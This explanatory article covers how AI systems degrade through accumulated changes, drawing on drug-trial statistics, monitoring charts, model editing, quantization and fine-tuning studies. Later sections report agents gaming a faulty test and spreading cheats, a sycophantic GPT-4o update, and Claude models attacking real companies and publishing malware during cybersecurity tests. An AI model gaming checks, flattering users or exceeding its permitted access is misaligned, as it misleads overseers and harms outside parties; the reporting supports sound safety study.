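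Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated chains of trials to see how often they would lead to the approval of an ineffective drug. Each chain began with a trial comparing a drug with a placebo, followed by ten non-inferiority trials in which each new drug had to keep at least half of the standard drug's benefit. If each drug's benefit stayed constant, this happened in at most 6% of chains. The figure rose to as much as 16.3% when the benefit declined from trial to trial because fewer of the patients could respond to that type of drug. It reached 48% in the worst case when the analysis also ignored uncertainty about how well the standard drug worked.

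In most of the simulations, the quality of new drugs did not depend on the current standard. In one variation, new drugs tended to be slightly worse than the current standard, and the share of chains that approved an ineffective drug rose from zero to 23% in one setting, even with the correct analysis. This variation is particularly relevant to AI updates because developers usually build each release from the previous one, so an uncorrected loss is likely to carry over in a similar way.

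Evidence from real trials is more reassuring, though hard to interpret. In *New Drug Approval* (2010), the US Government Accountability Office examined 18 drugs that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved on the basis of non-inferiority trials. Most of the margins were between 5% and 20%. The auditors found no evidence of biocreep in how companies had designed the trials, but noted that without a placebo group, nobody can measure whether it has occurred.

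Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, collected results from 63 registered trials and found that the new treatments did better on average than the old ones. A smaller review, *Design, analysis and reporting of active-control randomised trials*, found no such advantage in 12 non-inferiority studies.

Treatments that pass non-inferiority trials can be good on average even if many of them are worse than the standard. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation of Treatment*, took the margins and sample sizes from 174 trials and calculated how often a treatment that passed would really be worse than the standard. Assuming that 69% of the treatments entering such trials were worse, a median of 56% of those that passed were worse too. The 56% depends heavily on the assumed 69% and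 includes treatments that are only trivially worse.

Biocreep therefore seems uncommon among approved drugs, at least in the extreme form where a drug has no effect. But an AI operator would want to know about a decline long before its system became useless. *A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials* (2015) used a stricter standard, which counts it as harm to approve a drug meaningfully less effective than the best one available. By that standard, the risk could be great even if each drug's effect stayed constant.

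The study recommends comparing new drugs with the best available treatment. FDA officials told the auditors that later trials would most likely keep the same comparator unless a newer drug had proved superior. AI operators could adopt a similar rule. If one release improves the score by four points and the reference version stays the same, later releases could lose the whole gain and still pass. When a release is clearly better, the operator should confirm the improvement on new questions, in case the first result was lucky, and then make that release the new reference version.

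### Keeping a running total

An operator that can't rerun an old version can still compare its scores with a fixed target. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small shortfalls until they become too large to dismiss as chance. The statistician E. S. Page proposed it in 1954 for monitoring production, and surgeons have since used it to track their own results, for example in *Improving Outcomes Defending Patient Safety*, on robotic liver operations. To watch for a decline, the operator calculates

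*C*ᵢ = max(0, *C*ᵢ₋₁ + target − *x*ᵢ − *K*)

Here *x*ᵢ is the latest score, *C*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous total and *K* is an allowance for ordinary variation. The total can't fall below zero, so a long run of good scores can't offset a later decline. The operator investigates when the total exceeds a limit *H*. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, sets *K* at half the shift the operator wants to detect quickly and *H* at five standard deviations.

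Suppose the furniture shop tests its agent on 225 new conversations a day. The agent normally handles 90% of them correctly, so the daily score has a standard deviation of two points. To detect a fall of two points, the shop sets *K* at 1 and *H* at 10.

| Day | Score | Added to the total (90 − score − 1) | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 89 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 88 | 1 | 1 |
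| 4 | 90 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 87 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 88 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 86 | 3 | 6 |
| 8 | 89 | 0 | 6 |
| 9 | 86 | 3 | 9 |
| 10 | 87 | 2 | 11 |

The total passes the limit on day 10. An ordinary control chart would not have raised an alarm by then, because it does so only when a single score is more than three standard deviations from the target, which here means below 84%. Comparing each day with the day before would also miss the decline, since the score never falls by more than three points overnight.

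The textbook chapter gives the average number of readings each chart needs. Converted to the shop's daily scores, the figures are:

| Fall in the agent's average score | Days to an alarm, ordinary chart | Days to an alarm, CUSUM chart |
|---|---|---|
| None (a false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 1 point | 155 | 38 |
| 2 points | 44 | 10 |
| 6 points | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM chart detects small declines much sooner and raises fewer false alarms, but it detects large declines slightly later. According to the chapter, inspectors often run both charts together.

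The method also works for individual successes and failures. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, a paper on monitoring surgeons, uses the logarithm of the same probability ratio as Wald's sequential test. If the shop accepts a 1% failure rate for refunds but not 5%, each failure adds 1.61 to the total and each success subtracts 0.04, so it takes about 39 correct refunds in a row to cancel one failure.

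After repairing a fault, an operator can make the chart more sensitive by starting the total at half the limit. If a two-point fall remains after the repair, the average time to an alarm drops from about 10 days to 6. False alarms become only slightly more common, at one every 430 days on average.

The target has to stay fixed. If the shop resets it to the agent's latest average after every release, the earlier losses disappear from the total. But a fixed target can mislead if the work changes. If customers ask harder questions in December, for instance, the score would fall even if the agent had not changed. Everson-Stewart and Emerson's simulations had a similar difficulty because the standard drug worked less well when the patients changed.

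Running a fixed old version on the same new questions avoids this problem, because both versions are tested on the harder questions. It also measures the loss directly. But testing both versions every day takes more work, so the shop could use the CUSUM chart for daily monitoring and rerun the old version before each release or after an alarm.

### How useful changes combined into sycophancy

Changes can also add up to a fault within a single update. OpenAI combined several candidate improvements in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. The company's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic.

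The problem probably arose in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse, but OpenAI had no evidence that it generally did.

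As a simplified example of how separate tests can miss this, suppose a user describes a bad business plan. A candid answer scores one point higher than a flattering one on the main signal, but 0.4 points lower on each of three new signals. With any one of the new signals added, the candid answer still wins by 0.6 points, and with any two it wins by 0.2. With all three, the flattering answer wins by 0.2.

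OpenAI also tested the combined model, but not for sycophancy. It judged the trial with a small group of users partly by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company had used the same kind of rating in training, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to do well. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. Comparing the update with a fixed older version would have helped only if the comparison measured sycophancy.

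The best warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, some of whom felt vaguely uneasy about the model. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, a risk OpenAI's staff had discussed before, as some were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style. OpenAI gave the testers' unease less weight than users' favorable ratings, and later called the release the wrong decision. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published soon after the rollback, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback. By then, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

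OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. It has since promised to explain even small updates and to block a release over problems with the model's behavior, including those it can't measure precisely. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions before release.

### Three changes to Claude Code

The faults in Claude Code in spring 2026 affected different users at different times, and together they looked like one broad decline.

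| Change | In effect | Purpose | Result before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Slightly lower quality, much faster answers |
| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Quicker and cheaper return to a session | Passed code reviews and tests |
| Limits on the length of answers | 16 to 20 April | Less wordy answers from a new model | No decline in several weeks of tests |

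The first two changes overlapped for 12 days, and the third began six days after engineers fixed the second. Anthropic started looking into complaints in early March but had trouble distinguishing them from the usual variation in feedback. At first, neither its tests nor its staff's use of the program reproduced the problems.

The first change reduced how much Claude Code reasoned by default, because it had sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared frozen. Anthropic knowingly accepted slightly worse results in return for speed. Users could choose more reasoning, but most kept the default. Anthropic reversed the change after many users complained that the assistant seemed less intelligent. The tests had measured the tradeoff reasonably well, but the company had misjudged how much quality its users would give up.

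The second change contained a bug. The service keeps a temporary copy of the work it has done to process a conversation, so that it doesn't have to repeat that work on every turn. The copy expires after an hour without activity, and engineers wanted to reduce the processing needed when a user returned by removing old reasoning once. Because of the bug, the service removed all but the latest block of reasoning on every later turn. If a user sent a message while the assistant was using a tool, even the reasoning behind its current task disappeared. The assistant became forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Because the conversation kept changing, the service also had to reprocess more of it, which probably explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner.

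The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so a short test session would have missed it. Two unrelated experiments made it even harder to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most sessions even when staff tested the public version. Finding the cause took more than a week.

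Anthropic later asked two of its models to review the code that had introduced the bug. Claude Opus 4.7 found it when given all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but one known bug is little evidence of how many others such a review would catch or how often it would raise false alarms.

The third change told the assistant to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. It passed several weeks of tests. During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the instruction. It concluded that the limits, combined with other changes to the prompt, had harmed coding.

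A drop in one of many evaluations can be a coincidence. If an operator runs 20 independent tests of an unchanged system at the usual 5% significance level, at least one will raise a false alarm 64% of the time. The same drop in two models is less likely to be chance, though the second drop is weaker evidence if both models answered the same questions. Since the instruction was easy to remove, Anthropic had little reason to wait for stronger evidence.

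### Remedies and their cost in speed

Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. It will also add a waiting period and a gradual release for changes that might reduce quality. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has estimated how much its remedies will slow releases, but some should delay releases much less than others.

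Broader tests mainly take more computing power, because an operator can run many of them at once. They would probably have caught the length limits before release, but they would have missed the bug in idle sessions unless a test included an hour's pause or changed the program's clock to simulate one. More tests also produce more false alarms, which staff need time to investigate.

Removing changes one at a time can expose harmful combinations that testing each change separately would miss. In the example with three reward signals, adding any one to the old model looks harmless, but removing any one from the combined model restores the candid answer. The method can fail if two changes each cause the same harm, because removing either leaves the other in place. Engineers can delete a line from a prompt in seconds, but each removal of a training change may require another training run.

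Operators can save time by testing a batch of changes together and testing them individually only if the batch fails. If each of ten changes has a 5% chance of being harmful, the whole batch is harmless 60% of the time. With reliable tests, the operator needs about five tests on average instead of ten. However, an improvement from one change can hide a loss from another, so this works best when the operator examines several kinds of result rather than only the overall score.

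Waiting periods take more calendar time than any other remedy. A team that finishes three changes a week and gives each its own week of waiting needs three weeks to release one week's work. If the waiting periods overlap, the team may struggle, as Anthropic did, to tell the changes' effects apart, unless it assigns users to each change separately and at random. Waiting also helps only if somebody uses the system in a way that reveals the fault. The length limits passed weeks of internal testing, whereas OpenAI recognized the sycophancy within about two days of completing its release.

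A gradual release limits the number of people a fault can harm, but the operator has to keep users of the old and new versions separate. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly passing an inferior one can rise from 2.5% to as much as 10%. The same could happen if people in an AI trial get the new version on their phones and the old one on their laptops, because their results would make the two versions look more alike than they are.

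Slower releases also delay repairs, so returning to a version known to work should not require the same wait. Operators can reasonably move faster with changes that are easy to undo and whose faults would show quickly. Claude Code's lower reasoning setting was easy to undo, but it stayed in place for 34 days because the company took that long to decide that users' objections outweighed the gain in speed.

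Testers' doubts need not delay a release for long. If a tester feels a new model is slightly off, the operator can ask for examples and turn them into a small test. OpenAI could have spent a day writing prompts in which users described unwise plans, then compared the old and new models' answers.

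## Degradation that builds up in model weights and running agents

Companies' incident reports rarely show how quickly small losses build up, because several things change at once and nobody tests the system after each step. Researchers have instead repeated one kind of change hundreds or thousands of times and measured its effects along the way. Some of these experiments change a model's weights, while others keep an agent's weights the same as its notes and messages pile up.

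### Editing one fact at a time

Model editing changes a single fact in a model, such as who is president, without retraining it. Many methods alter a small part of the weights. ROME, an early one, works on a single layer. It finds the internal signal that would make the model produce the new answer, then adjusts the layer's weights so that the question triggers that signal. MEMIT, a later method, spreads the change over several layers. For each layer, it chooses the new weights *W* that minimize

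λ × Σ |*Wk* − *W*₀*k*|² + Σ |*Wq* − *v*|²

*W*₀ is the old weights, each *k* is an input whose result should stay the same, each *q* is an input for a fact that should change, and *v* is the signal that *q* should trigger. The first sum penalizes damage to other knowledge, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty keeps the damage from each edit small but doesn't eliminate it.

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, edited models with 1.5 billion and 6 billion parameters up to 1,000 times in a row. With the editing method ROME, almost every new edit worked at first, so a check of the latest fact would have passed. But the models gradually lost facts from earlier edits and got worse at four language tasks. Then, somewhere between the 100th edit and the 1,000th, a model would suddenly lose most of the edited facts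 and become useless for the language tasks.

The gradual loss was cumulative degradation, but *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) attributes the collapse to single "disabling edits", which break a model no matter when they occur in the sequence. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, these edits moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as normal edits did. A quick check of the size of each weight change would therefore have caught the disabling edits, but not the gradual loss.

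### Perplexity as a quick alarm

Running a full set of tests after every edit takes too long, so Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, proposed checking perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text:

perplexity = e^(−average log probability of each token)

A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. In a first trial, 50 sentences were enough to find models that a single edit had broken. After one edit, GPT-2 XL got a perfect score on the usual check of unrelated facts, but its perplexity was above 6,000 and it scored 55% on a common-sense test where guessing would score 50%. After another edit, the model failed that check completely, although its perplexity was only 68 and it scored 71% on the common-sense test.

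Yang and colleagues recommended perplexity only for detecting drastic changes, and later work supports that limit. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits to a seven-billion-parameter model and then tested it on 174 facts the edits had not touched. Each test gave the model a document that agreed or disagreed with its original answer and compared the probabilities of two possible answers. If the model handles evidence well, its choice should be more likely to be right when the gap between the probabilities is large. Anand calculated the error rate among the decisions with the largest gaps, then among increasingly large shares of the decisions. The last column of the table gives the rise in the average of these error rates.

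| Change to the model | MMLU score | Perplexity | Rise in average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.75% | 9.8 | 0 |
| Light random noise | 62.50% | 9.9 | 0.5 points |
| Cautious fine-tuning on each fact | 62.75% | 29.0 | 10.7 points |
| MEMIT | 60.50% | 11.5 | 10.2 points |
| Heavy random noise | 37.25% | 26.0 | 8.8 points |

Cautious fine-tuning did not change the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. The MMLU scores are all multiples of 0.25 points, which suggests the test had about 400 questions, so it could have missed a real change of two or three points. But a loss of that size would not explain the damage to the model's use of evidence, because heavy noise lowered the MMLU score by 25 points and damaged the use of evidence less.

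Perplexity would have exposed the effect of the cautious fine-tuning, but only if compared with the original model's. It rose from 9.8 to 29, or about 0.1% per edit if the rise was steady. The MEMIT edits raised perplexity only slightly, yet they left the model almost as bad at using evidence as the fine-tuning did. In a deliberately harsh test that supplied a correct document, an outdated one and a misleading one for each question, these edits lowered accuracy from 59% to 45%.

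The usual measures of editing can miss a total breakdown of the model. In three of the five model-method pairings Anand tested, the model ended up scoring at chance level on MMLU, while the edits still appeared completely successful.

### Editing methods that last longer

Newer methods can make far more edits before a model breaks down. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, found that the edited weights kept growing, to more than ten times their original size with MEMIT, so that the edited layers increasingly overrode the rest of the model. Editing also made models too confident in new facts. One model gave edited facts an average probability of 99%, compared with 49% for facts it had learned in ordinary training. By limiting the growth and stopping each edit sooner, the team made 10,000 edits without losing performance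 on six general tasks. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) reports a method that avoided collapse over 20,877 edits, although performance on one task declined noticeably. With earlier methods, performance was close to zero within about 4,000 edits.

In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied methods that rescale each update using running averages from all the earlier ones. This keeps the updates small and reduces interference between them. Earlier edits made later ones more successful, so a long series of edits doesn't have to make a model worse. The team tested sequences of up to two million edits, but checked general ability only up to 30,000, on five language tasks. None of those tasks measured how a model weighs conflicting documents, the ability Anand found was damaged.

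The number of edits a method can handle also varies widely between experiments. AlphaEdit handled about 3,000 edits in its developers' work. A 2026 study, *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, found one model stable on one test until about 5,000 edits, after which its score dropped sharply. In Anand's experiment with a different model, AlphaEdit had failed by 1,000 edits. *ManiEdit* (2026), which tested edits of longer passages, found that one recent method reduced an MMLU score from 70.4% to 9.3% within 100 edits. In tests closer to real use, *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that after up to 1,000 edits, all but one of the methods produced the intended answer only 9.3% of the time on average. An operator therefore can't rely on a published limit and has to keep testing its own model against the unedited version as edits accumulate.

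### Compression that leaves the average intact

Storing weights at lower precision adds a tiny rounding error to almost every weight in a single step. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) tested six ways of doing this on seven standard benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of the original, yet up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong.

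Many of the changes cancel out because the models were usually less certain when they were wrong, so a small disturbance changed their wrong answers more easily. This helps make up for the fact that, on a four-choice question, a changed wrong answer can become another wrong answer. In one 4-bit version of the largest Llama 2 model, 5% of the right answers and 13% of the wrong ones changed. If the original model got 600 of 1,000 questions right, compression would spoil 30 right answers and change 52 wrong ones, and perhaps 24 of those 52 would become right. Accuracy would fall by only 0.6 points, although 54 answers would have switched between right and wrong. Perplexity can hide changes in the same way, because higher probabilities for some tokens offset lower ones for others.

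These switches matter if people use the model for tasks unlike the test. Dutta and colleagues found that versions with many switched answers did worse in two-turn conversations, as judged by GPT-4. In *BEFORE THE FLIP* (2026), Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues examined a 4-bit model that answers yes-or-no questions about images. Only 265 of 9,000 answers switched, and accuracy barely changed. But the underlying scores could still move toward the scores the model gave when the researchers replaced the image with an average one. The compressed model may have relied less on the image.

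An operator with access to token probabilities can measure the amount of change without any correct answers. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 19 models with 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies. The useful quantity was the total variation distance between the original's probabilities *p* and the copy's probabilities *q* for the next token:

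distance = ½ × Σ |*p* − *q*|

If this distance averages 0.05 over a long text, the most likely token changes at about 5% of positions. The median ratio between the two figures was 1.05, although the rule worked less well on code for two models. This is a quick measure of how different the copy is, but it doesn't show whether the differences are harmful.

### Compressed models that refuse less, or more

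For safety, the choice of test matters more than its size. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 51 combinations of model and storage format. In nine of them, text quality improved or stayed within two points of the original, but the share of harmful requests the model refused fell by 12 to 68 points. An operator who checked only quality could have approved all nine. Testing with even a few dozen harmful requests would have exposed the largest drops. The study covered models of up to about seven billion parameters and relied on AI judges, so it is weak evidence about the largest commercial models.

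Compression can also make a model refuse more. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested three small models. The 4-bit version of one Llama model complied with 34.8% of prompts designed to get around its refusals, down from 45.0% before compression, but it also refused more harmless requests written in a similar style. In a different test, a Qwen model instead produced harmful content more often after compression, 24% of the time compared with 18%. The third model showed no significant change.

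Kaya then altered the weights at random by the same amount as the rounding had. These changes had almost no effect on average, so the particular pattern of rounding errors must have mattered. Another common 4-bit format changed neither the Llama model's behavior nor the Qwen model's. The operator therefore has to test the exact copy it plans to use, but the test can be short. On the 400 prompts for the Llama model, 54 results changed in one direction and 13 in the other, and by the formula for paired tests, about 125 prompts would usually be enough to detect a shift like that. Changes on individual prompts mean little, however, because in another test 8-bit versions changed the result for 3% to 10% of prompts without clearly changing the overall rate.

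### Fine-tuning on harmless or narrow data

Fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) summarizes earlier experiments in which harmless training data had this effect. Examples containing lists, bullet points or mathematics tended to weaken refusals the most. In another experiment, training on a narrow harmful task led to unsafe answers on unrelated subjects.

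*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports tests of the seven-billion-parameter models Llama 2 and Mistral after fine-tuning on math problems, the sentiment of short texts, or code. Attempts to get harmful answers succeeded more often after fine-tuning, especially when the training data contained harmful examples.

An operator who fine-tunes a model on mathematics will probably test it on mathematics, where its score should have improved, and this test can miss a loss of safety. Screening the training data may not help either. According to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), some examples that weaken safety are hard to filter out because they contain nothing toxic. The paper cites evidence that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer and depends on a small part of the weights, which may explain why unrelated training can undo it. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026)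 also cites work in which a model acquired behavioral traits from seemingly unrelated data.

Directly comparing refusals before and after fine-tuning is a better check. If the share of harmful requests that the model complies with rises from 2% to 10%, a test with about 135 requests per version will detect the change 80% of the time. An operator that fine-tunes its model repeatedly should also compare it with the version from before the first round, because comparing only consecutive versions with a test of this size would almost never detect a rise of one percentage point per round.

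Repairs also need testing. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports that one model, after narrow training, described a skydiving scene that was not in the picture. An AI judge scored the answer 95 for misalignment. Further training on harmless data lowered the score to 55, but the retrained model's answer was still judgmental and relied on stereotypes. One example can't establish how often such repairs are incomplete.

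### Training on a model's own output

Developers often add model-written text to their training data. If each new model learns only from the previous model's output, errors build up. Researchers call this model collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes an early stage, in which rare cases disappear, and a late one, in which the output loses most of its variety and no longer resembles the original data.

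Rare cases disappear first when each new model is trained on the previous model's output. Suppose that one customer question in 1,000 is about gift cards, and that each new model is trained on 1,000 questions written by the previous model and reproduces their proportions. There is a 37% chance that the first 1,000 questions include none about gift cards, and then no later model can bring the subject back. After ten generations, the chance that it has disappeared is 84%. A subject that made up 10% of the original questions will typically still be within about three percentage points of that share.

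Average scores could therefore look normal during the early stage, and a small random test would probably include no gift-card questions. The operator can instead keep a list of rare cases from the original data and test each one. A small loss after the first generation is also a poor guide to later losses. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that for data with a normal distribution, the expected distance from the original after *T* generations is at least

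1 − e^(−*cT*²)

where *c* depends on the complexity of the data and the size of the samples. When *cT*² is small, this minimum grows with the square of *T*, so it is about 100 times as large after ten generations as after one.

All of this assumes that each generation's text replaces the original data, but developers can avoid that. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) tested both replacing the earlier data with each generation's output and adding the output to it. Replacing the data led toward collapse, while adding to it avoided collapse across a range of model sizes and designs. If developers added data in the gift-card example, the original question would stay in every training set, so the subject could never vanish completely.

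It is less clear how much original data a developer needs. *The Deterministic Horizon* argues that even 1% original data changes the outcome, while *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that the share must be high enough to keep training stable. *Context Collapse* cites a more pessimistic theoretical result that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. But failing to improve is much milder than losing existing abilities. Keeping the original data seems to prevent most of the loss, though it doesn't guarantee that synthetic data will be useful.

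### Errors that agents store and reuse

An agent can get worse while its weights stay the same. The Claude Code bug of spring 2026 deleted reasoning the assistant still needed. But an agent that keeps its notes can also have problems, especially if it repeatedly rewrites them.

In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 a set of 19 visual puzzles that it could solve every time without memory. The model then turned its correct solutions into written lessons. It still solved every puzzle when it wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, but when it revised the lessons after each puzzle, it solved only about 53% by the tenth round. Both versions started from the same correct solutions, so the repeated rewriting must have caused the loss.

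In the study, rewriting often removed the conditions under which a lesson applied, or merged lessons from unrelated tasks. For example, the furniture shop's agent might record that a manager refunded a flood-damaged sofa without a receipt. A later revision could shorten this to "damaged furniture needs no receipt", and the next to "refunds need no receipt".

Memory often helps at first, so a check soon after the operator switches it on could be misleading. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues let a coding agent manage its own notes over 400 steps, using four different models.

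| Model | Without memory | Best score with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

The best score in any series is partly luck, so measuring from it exaggerates the later decline. Still, all four models fell at least ten points from their best scores, and two ended up below the scores they had without memory. After 400 steps, only Claude Sonnet 5 still scored higher than it had without memory.

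Deleting a faulty note from an agent's memory may not remove the error. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a loop in which an agent follows a bad rule, records what it did, and later derives the same rule from that record. The evidence for this loop is a statistical association between older and newer rules, which is suggestive rather than conclusive. A 2025 study, *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, similarly found that agents did worse when their stored examples contained errors than when researchers had replaced those examples with correct ones.

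Keeping the raw records and writing fresh guidance for each task seems to work better. Wang and colleagues tested an agent that discards this guidance after use, and it had the highest success rate of eight methods in seven of nine combinations of model and test. With one model, it completed 96% of simulated household tasks, compared with 85% for an agent that stored its rules. This only reduces the problem, because the raw records keep growing and can still carry errors forward.

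To check an agent after an incident, the operator can run the same tasks with its current memory, an empty memory, and an older saved copy of its memory. If the agent does better with the empty memory, its stored notes are probably part of the problem.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work in teams can also pick up bad behavior from one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which about 20,000 agents had to solve programming problems. One of the visible tests was faulty, so correct code always failed it. The agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

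When agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read a shared record of their teammates' earlier code, marked as accepted or rejected. If the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% if it contained only honest work. A quick check of one agent working alone would have greatly underestimated how often agents cheat after seeing an accepted cheat.

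In the opening round, 33% of the agents in teams cheated, even though the record was still empty and they had no example to copy. Vaid traced this to a statement in the team instructions that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 single agents given this statement, 30 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 agents in a team with an empty record and no such statement.

Rejecting the bad code gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then received the record still cheated. In another experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. Agents may have copied rejected cheats because the code still works and passes the test. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came early, before the cheat was marked as accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents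 cheated if the record didn't show acceptance, and 82% if it did.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and set up one agent in each network to cheat in every round. Every agent could read the code of six neighbors, none of it marked as accepted. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Some of this cheating may have had a cause other than exposure to cheating, because in a separate experiment 14% of agents cheated after reading only honest code that had failed the test. When honest agents in the networks posted warnings, the share that cheated after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%.

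The habit sometimes carried over to new work. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had read an accepted cheat cheated again on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. Starting a new conversation may therefore remove much of the effect, at least when the notes don't contain the cheat.

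Most of these experiments used one model, and all involved programming problems with a single faulty test. Other OpenAI models and two small open models also cheated more after reading an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Because the danger depends on the model, someone checking a team of agents should test each model with both an empty record and a copy of the team's actual record, and remove rejected code from the record before the agents resume work.

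## What a full re-evaluation finds that a quick one does not

Vaid could run thousands of agents to find out how cheating spreads, but an operator dealing with an incident may have only a few days. A longer investigation can add many more runs. Comparing a quick assessment with a full one of the same events helps show how much that changes the verdict. Anthropic published both in 2026, after Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. A week into its review, the company judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how reliably a model acts as people intend). Six weeks later, it withdrew part of that judgment.

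### A verdict within a week

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had found three incidents by the next day. The review covered 141,006 runs.

In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional company's simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said there was no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that built the tests.

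| Model | What it did | Anthropic's view in July | Anthropic's view in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, in four runs | The most serious impact, and the only model to continue after recognizing a real system | Reckless, but mostly held back in replays that made its lack of permission clear |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed | Wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation | The most worrying case, because it disregarded strong evidence |
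| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system | Stopped by itself on recognizing a real company | Stopped in only 5.5% of replays |

In July, Anthropic reasoned that because the models had been told they had no internet access, they could arguably treat whatever they found as part of the exercise. It was encouraged that the newest model had stopped without prompting, but warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

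The weak point in this argument was that it inferred what the models believed from what they wrote as they worked. In September, Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. After the longer investigation, it identified biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even if that could cause harm.

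### An incident outside the first search

The quick review also missed an incident. Anthropic had used AI agents to find the tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and the agents overlooked some. Staff discovered the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. The missing transcripts included a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's machine. Because this incident was not among the 141,006 runs originally reviewed, reading those runs more carefully would not have revealed it.

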